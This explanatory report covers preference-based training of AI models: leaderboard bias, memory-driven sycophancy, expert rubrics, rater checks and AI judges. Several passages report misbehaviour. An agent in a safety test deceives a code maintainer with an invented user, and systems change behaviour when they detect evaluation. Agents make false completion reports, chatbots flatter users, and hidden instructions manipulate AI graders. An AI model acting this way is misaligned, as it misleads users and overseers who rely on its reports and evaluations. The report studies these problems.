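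LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any company may test several versions of a model, and that fresh votes soon remove the bias from picking the best one. It also said that *The Leaderboard Illusion* contains factual errors, and The Decoder reports that it particularly disputes the claim that entering several versions automatically gives an advantage. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's initial response didn't address the incentive to enter dozens of models and hide the losers.

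The operators are right that new votes will erode a lead that came from luck, but they won't erode the lead of a version that appeals more to the site's visitors. Collecting more votes can't settle whether that version deserves its lead, because that depends on what the votes measure. Pleasing people who bring their own questions is arguably a real achievement, but the Llama 4 episode suggests that it can differ from what people value when they use a model for their own work. The evidence from that episode is mostly users' impressions.

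### Arena in 2026

Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the model's release. In March 2026 it started turning 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into contests between two, and found two new biases. Visitors favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model they had just been talking to, perhaps because the answer continued in a familiar manner. Arena now corrects for both biases in the same way as for style.

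In June 2026 Arena launched a separate ranking for agents, which carry out tasks such as writing and running code. It infers success or failure from users' behaviour, such as whether they download the finished file, complain or try again. These signals can mislead too. One score measured how well a model fixed its mistakes after a user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. Arena changed the formula in September. In October it added an index of more serious failures, including unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete.

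### When the chatbot remembers the user

OpenAI had noticed that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this with histories from 38 American students, who used a chatbot for two weeks and sent it 90 messages on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. Each dilemma ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" An AI judge counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't hint at any fault.

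The researchers tested each model with no history, with a student's past conversations, and with a short memory profile drawn from those conversations. The table gives the share of sycophantic replies with no history and the change in that share, in percentage points, when the model had the conversations or the profile.

| Model | No history | Past conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
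| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Unlike the GPT-4o episode, this was a controlled comparison, so the added material very likely caused the increases, though it is less clear which part of it did. The memory profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction mattered more than the facts about the student. Even unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the student raised sycophancy by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini. The researchers built the profiles themselves, so commercial memory features may behave differently.

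The study doesn't show that preference training caused the tendency, which would require testing the same models before and after training. It does suggest that ordinary comparisons can miss it. A paid rater who compares two answers to a stranger's prompt usually sees none of the user's history, so can't penalise a reply that becomes more flattering only when the chatbot has that history. GPT 5.1's results suggest that developers can avoid the problem, at least on dilemmas like these.

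### How developers set goals now

Developers have moved away from relying on comparisons alone, as OpenAI's list of reward signals shows. They also use programs that check answers, AI judges, and written principles such as the Model Spec and *Claude's Constitution*. Even Arena now uses an AI judge to decide whether an agent was at fault when its command failed.

Each of these has people make the decision at an earlier stage instead. They have to write the principles, choose what the program checks, and decide how to weight signals that conflict. OpenAI's accounts don't describe a formula for choosing the weights, and the company says it is always experimenting with new signals.

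People's choices still matter for qualities such as tone, and for deciding whether a new model is ready. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two replies and asks which is better. Cai and Li note that users know their own questions best but have no incentive to choose carefully. The company also can't easily check users' choices, because it doesn't control what they ask and can't require them to judge the same pair again.

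### A warning from one of the method's originators

Paul Christiano helped bring human comparisons to deep neural networks in 2017. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton regard RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because training rewards a system for getting a high score, which is different from teaching it to help people.

Field's main example came from a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on a public site to complete a challenge, then invented a user to persuade the software's maintainer that the code was acceptable. The case shows a system deceiving a human reviewer to reach its goal, but it is weak evidence about preference comparisons because he does not connect the behaviour to them.

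*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) also reports the expert's view that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them, and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. If so, an answer that a rater approves of may not show how the system would act elsewhere, however carefully the rater reads it.

Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects improved graders and fixes for systems that game their rewards to help for the next few generations of models, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). But he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

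## Trials of better questions, better raters and replacements for raters

Developers usually collect comparisons by asking a busy rater they don't know to click on the better of two answers. Some of the faults described so far may come from this routine rather than from comparisons themselves. Researchers can test this by separately changing the question, the rater, and whether a person judges at all.

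A change to preference comparisons helps if it restores one of the four conditions they have to meet: the rater has a preference, the rater can see what matters, the rater's choice reflects that preference, and pooling many choices gives a goal worth pursuing. For example, hindsight feedback lets people see the consequences of an answer, and Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) changes how choices are pooled.

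### Lawyers with and without a scoresheet

The main alternative to a comparison is a rubric, a list of criteria on which an answer earns or loses points. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the two methods on 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause or drafting questions for a first client interview. Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to write three answers to each task, one "excellent", one "good" and one "intermediate" in qualities such as depth, precision and completeness. Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged the answers. They alternated between comparing a task's three answers in pairs and scoring each answer with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task.

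| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the intended order, all lawyers pooled | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Pairs in which one lawyer's judgement favoured the better answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

This is the strongest evidence in favour of comparisons. The judges were experts, the tasks resembled their real work, and neither method had defined which answer was better. Comparisons also did better than rubrics with each of the eight AI models the researchers tried as graders.

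The first row of the table looks more impressive than the second because pooling removes individual mistakes. Each task had about 17 judgements per pair of quality levels. If each judgement is right 66.9% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Pooling didn't fix the rubric results, because a better and a worse answer earned the same points on a criterion about three quarters of the time, and adding lawyers would only have measured the rubric scores more precisely.

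However, the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. The researchers therefore had Claude write new versions of the weaker answers that were longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs. They had chosen the excellent answer 70.3% of the time before, and now chose it 43.7% of the time. If length helps the longer answer equally in both cases, and nothing else changes,

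0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 and 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

where L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else. This gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over guessing, with a plausible range of roughly 44% to 94%.

That 66% isn't necessarily bias, since a longer legal answer may contain more useful analysis, so some lawyers may have been right to switch. But if the answers were equally long, the excellent one would win only about 57% of comparisons, not far above the rubrics' 54.2%. The follow-up covered only comparisons, so it's unclear how much of the rubrics' smaller success also came from length.

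The "right" order was also just the order Claude had been told to produce, so a rubric that rewarded other qualities would do badly in this test without being wrong. Rubrics can also show where an answer fell short. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, calls comparisons the strongest challenge to rubrics for ranking answers, but considers them better suited to leaderboards than to exams. It also reports that an AI judge that used the rubric while comparing answers graded US law exams as well as ordinary rubric grading did, so developers may not have to choose between the two.

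The lawyers' trial supports the third condition, because experts conveyed their judgement better with a click than with a scoresheet. It is much weaker evidence on whether raters notice false statements, since the levels differed in depth and care, not in planted errors. It also doesn't help with pooling the views of people who want different things.

### Recording how much better

Whitfill and Slocum asked raters how much they would pay for the better answer in each pair. Raters reported that this question added only 6% to 10% to the time they spent per pair. Their responses distinguish between pairs that an ordinary dataset would record identically, as one win each. In one pair, a question about data structures had received a proper answer and the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and the proper answer was worth 6.34 more on the study's scale. In another, both answers explained the term "nuclear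 family" accurately, and the better one was worth 0.13 more.

A model trained on payments predicted new payments with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain choices. This test favours the first model, because only it could learn the scale of payments from its training data.

Asking raters to state the strength of a preference may add less. Raters for MultiPref had marked each preference as clear or slight. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to give clear preferences larger score gaps than slight ones. They compared strengths only within one rater's judgements, since raters may use the labels differently. The average score on RewardBench 2 rose by 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. When they instead measured strength by agreement among a pair's four raters, the score rose by 3.0 points, and the model needed about 30% fewer pairs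 to match ordinary training. Using the time raters took to choose did not help, perhaps because they were also filling in other parts of the form.

Agreement between raters is a practical signal for developers who already have several raters per pair, but it shares a weakness with the Bradley-Terry curve, because raters also split when a serious error is hard to see. Payments have a similar limit, because a rater who doesn't notice the error won't pay to correct it. Recording the strength of a preference therefore gives developers more information about that preference, but it doesn't help the rater notice errors.

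The sums that raters name also give developers better data for combining different people's preferences, but not a rule for combining them. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's payments by how much they vary, so that people who name large sums don't dominate. This assumes that everyone cares about the answers about equally.

### Ties and reasons

A tie button lets raters report that they have no preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants called two answers "about the same" in 148 of 821 judgements (18%), even though the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially. A forced choice would have recorded a preference in all 148 cases.

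The benefit depends on what developers do with the ties. Suppose 30 of 100 raters prefer A, 10 prefer B and 60 see no difference. If the developer drops the ties, A wins 75% of the remaining comparisons, and the fitted score gap is 1.1. If the developer counts each tie as half a win for each answer, as Christiano and colleagues did, A wins 60% and the gap is 0.4. Dropping ties makes a weak preference look strong, but many training methods do it because they require a winner for every pair.

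Asking raters for reasons is harder to recommend, because Wu's participants often gave good reasons for an answer they had rejected. A reason written after the choice may therefore not be what led to it. Wu suggests having raters state their criteria before they choose. This might help people without a settled preference form one on grounds they would endorse, but comparisons with a reason for each criterion are still untested, according to *SoK*.

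### Checking raters against themselves

Companies often have an expert re-judge some of a rater's pairs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compared this with giving raters some of the same pairs twice. They assume that a rater judges a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. Then

chance of matching the expert = (1 + cη) / 2

chance of repeating the earlier choice = (1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

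Here c measures how strongly careful raters and experts tend to prefer the same answer. It is the average over pairs of 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p is the chance that a careful rater chooses the first answer and q is the chance that an expert does. A careful rater who sees a pair again changes their choice with probability δ/2. Repeated pairs give more information about η than expert checks do when 1 − δ is greater than c.

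Suppose 70% of careful raters and 70% of experts would choose A. Then c is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16, and even a perfectly careful rater would match the expert only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for someone tossing a coin. If careful raters repeat their own choices 90% of the time, 1 − δ is 0.8. The number of checks needed for a given precision is roughly inversely proportional to the square of these figures, so the expert would have to check about (0.8 / 0.16)² = 25 times as many pairs.

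The condition may not always hold. Doubling an agreement rate and subtracting one gives either cη or (1 − δ)η. The result is 0.36 for the ten people who repeated 68% of their choices after three days. Anthropic's researchers matched their raters 63% of the time, which gives 0.26, lower than 0.36, and so favours repeated pairs. Stiennon and colleagues' researchers matched their raters 77% of the time, which gives 0.54, higher than 0.36, and so favours expert checks. These figures come from different tasks and people, so a company would have to measure both rates on its own data.

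For three of the four public datasets used in the calculations, experts would have to check between 100 and 500 pairs per rater to tell careful raters from careless ones with reasonable confidence. With that much checking, the company might as well have the experts do the labelling. The evidence for using repeated pairs comes from theory and calculations like these, not from a live trial.

Repeated pairs can reveal raters who are careless or have no view, but not a rater who always picks the longer answer, because that rater is perfectly consistent. Liu and colleagues also find that bonuses based on these checks should rise steadily with measured quality instead of jumping at a threshold. If the measure is consistency, a rater who follows a simple rule such as "pick the longer one" would earn the full bonus with very little reading.

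### Giving reliable raters more say

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, keep all the raters but trust some more than others. Their method, RGPO, estimates the true verdict on each pair (A, B or a tie) and how often each rater reports it correctly, using each estimate to refine the other until both stabilize. Training then skips pairs judged to be ties and gives extra weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

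The researchers trained two language models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 with three methods, DPO and two of its relatives. RGPO improved 32 of 36 test scores, 15 of them by more than chance would easily explain. With DPO on MultiPref, one model's win rate on ArenaHard rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Simply dropping the pairs on which raters had been least confident raised it to 45.2%, about half of that gain. The largest improvement, from 6.1% to 26.1%, only partly made up for a training run that had badly damaged the model, which had scored 36.9% before any of this training.

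RGPO assumes that each pair has a true preference behind the conflicting votes. If three quarters of raters always liked detailed answers and the rest always liked brief ones, with nobody making a mistake, the method would probably take the majority's choices as the truth and rate the minority as unreliable. It could even treat a minority rater's vote for the brief answer as evidence for the detailed one, because that rater consistently votes against the majority.

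Huang and colleagues say the true preference is a statistical device for combining votes, not a claim that one answer is objectively correct. In their ICML 2026 summary, they also acknowledge that people may have different standards. But the label affects the minority in the same way whatever it is called. Zhang and colleagues had traced most disagreement in these same two datasets to taste and unclear requests, so the assumption of a single true preference is doubtful for the data on which Huang and colleagues tested it. Distributional reward models at least record the split. RGPO is a reasonable way to correct for careless clicks and forced choices between equal answers. It classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple pooling. But it assumes an answer to the question of whose preferences count.

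### Raters with search engines and AI assistants

Unlike these methods, an AI critic might help raters notice mistakes by pointing out possible errors for them to check. The closest evidence comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), in which raters received several kinds of help at once. The same people labelled three batches of pairs under different conditions, and the researchers measured how much each batch improved a reward model that scored 71.0 on average across several benchmarks.

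| What raters had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines and AI assistants, under strict rules | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Raters had to use a search engine to check facts and an AI model to run code, but weren't allowed to leave the decision to the AI. The first gain could be chance, since the batches differed by up to 0.6 points, but the last is too large for that. It's good evidence that raters do better when they can check what they read, which the other remedies don't help them do. The trial doesn't separate the AI's contribution from the search engine's. The benchmarks also reward factual accuracy, so they may not show how such help affects judgements of taste. The notes told raters which qualities to look for, so the AI helped to set the standard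 as well as to apply it.

This trial was part of a larger project that combined human and AI judgement. People carefully labelled a small set of pairs. AI judges then labelled many more, using similar pairs from the human set as examples, and the team kept looking for pairs that its reward model got wrong. The team kept 26 million of the 40 million pairs, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on them beat all other open reward models on seven benchmarks. The team also took discarded pairs whose labels seemed reversed, switched the labels and added the pairs to the training data. This raised the average score from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many labels in public datasets are reversed.

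Human input seems to have been essential. In a test of one round, filtering new pairs with AI judges alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. The AI judges' filtering raised the score by 0.9 more when they were shown similar pairs that people had labelled.

### AI judges on their own

AI judges don't get bored, and they can read both answers to the end. Wu tested whether they also stand by their choices, using a version of the experiment in which people rarely noticed a swap. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs of answers and explained their choices. Wu then calmly and falsely told them that they had preferred the other answer. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

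The models did much better than the human participants, but they could still see what they had written. When Wu had them record a choice without an explanation, four models accepted the false claim much more often. For one of them, DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every case, perhaps by rereading the answers.

In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model switched its choice 91.4% of the time. This figure covers 13 models, because a coding error spoiled the test for two others. A judge trying to predict what people like could reasonably treat a person's opinion as evidence, but Wu always argued for the opposite answer, whatever its merits. The models were also mostly small or from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

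The text of an answer can influence the judge even in an ordinary labelling run, where nobody argues with the judge. SoK cites a test in which instructions hidden in an answer manipulated rubric-based AI graders in 56.9% of attempts. A policy in training could learn to write such instructions if they raised its reward.

A model that judges consistently may still prefer different answers from the ones users prefer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared GPT-5.2's choices with 291 clear preferences that people had expressed about answers to their own questions. GPT-5.2 matched the user's preference 58.1% of the time when given the question, the answers and the stored facts about the user, and 59.6% when also given a list of criteria. Always choosing the answer that ignored the stored facts would have matched 55.0%, and the margin of error with so few pairs is about 6 points. A Skywork-Reward-V2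 model, despite its benchmark results, matched 58.8% without the stored facts and 52.9% with them.

The models mostly erred by favouring the personalised answer. Users preferred it in 45% of these pairs, whereas GPT-5.2 chose it in 67% and the Skywork model in 81% when given the stored facts. Light training on the users' choices would tend to make personalised answers slightly less common, while training on either model's choices would make them more common.

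Agreement between AI judges wouldn't reveal this problem. Suppose two judges each match people's choices 60% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of pairs. If they instead agree on 90%, each is right alone on 5% of pairs, so both are right on 55% and both are wrong on 35%. Adding more judges of the same kind would leave most of these shared errors uncorrected. The high agreement suggests that the judges respond to the same features of the answers, which may be length or confidence as easily as quality. A stronger model also doesn't necessarily judge more like people do. In Yang and colleagues' legal comparisons, GPT-5.4's rankings had an average correlation of 0.38 with the lawyers' rankings, compared with 0.61 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

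AI judges can therefore make up for carelessness, and sometimes help with errors that people miss, but the preferences a developer should want to record still have to come from people. In the reward model from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, AI graders and simple counts measure 12 features of each pair, and people's comparisons determine how much weight each feature gets. The model predicted the choices of people it hadn't been trained on 72.8% of the time, 13 percentage points better than the AI judge with a list of criteria. The two features with the largest weights were the number of headings and the length of the answer.
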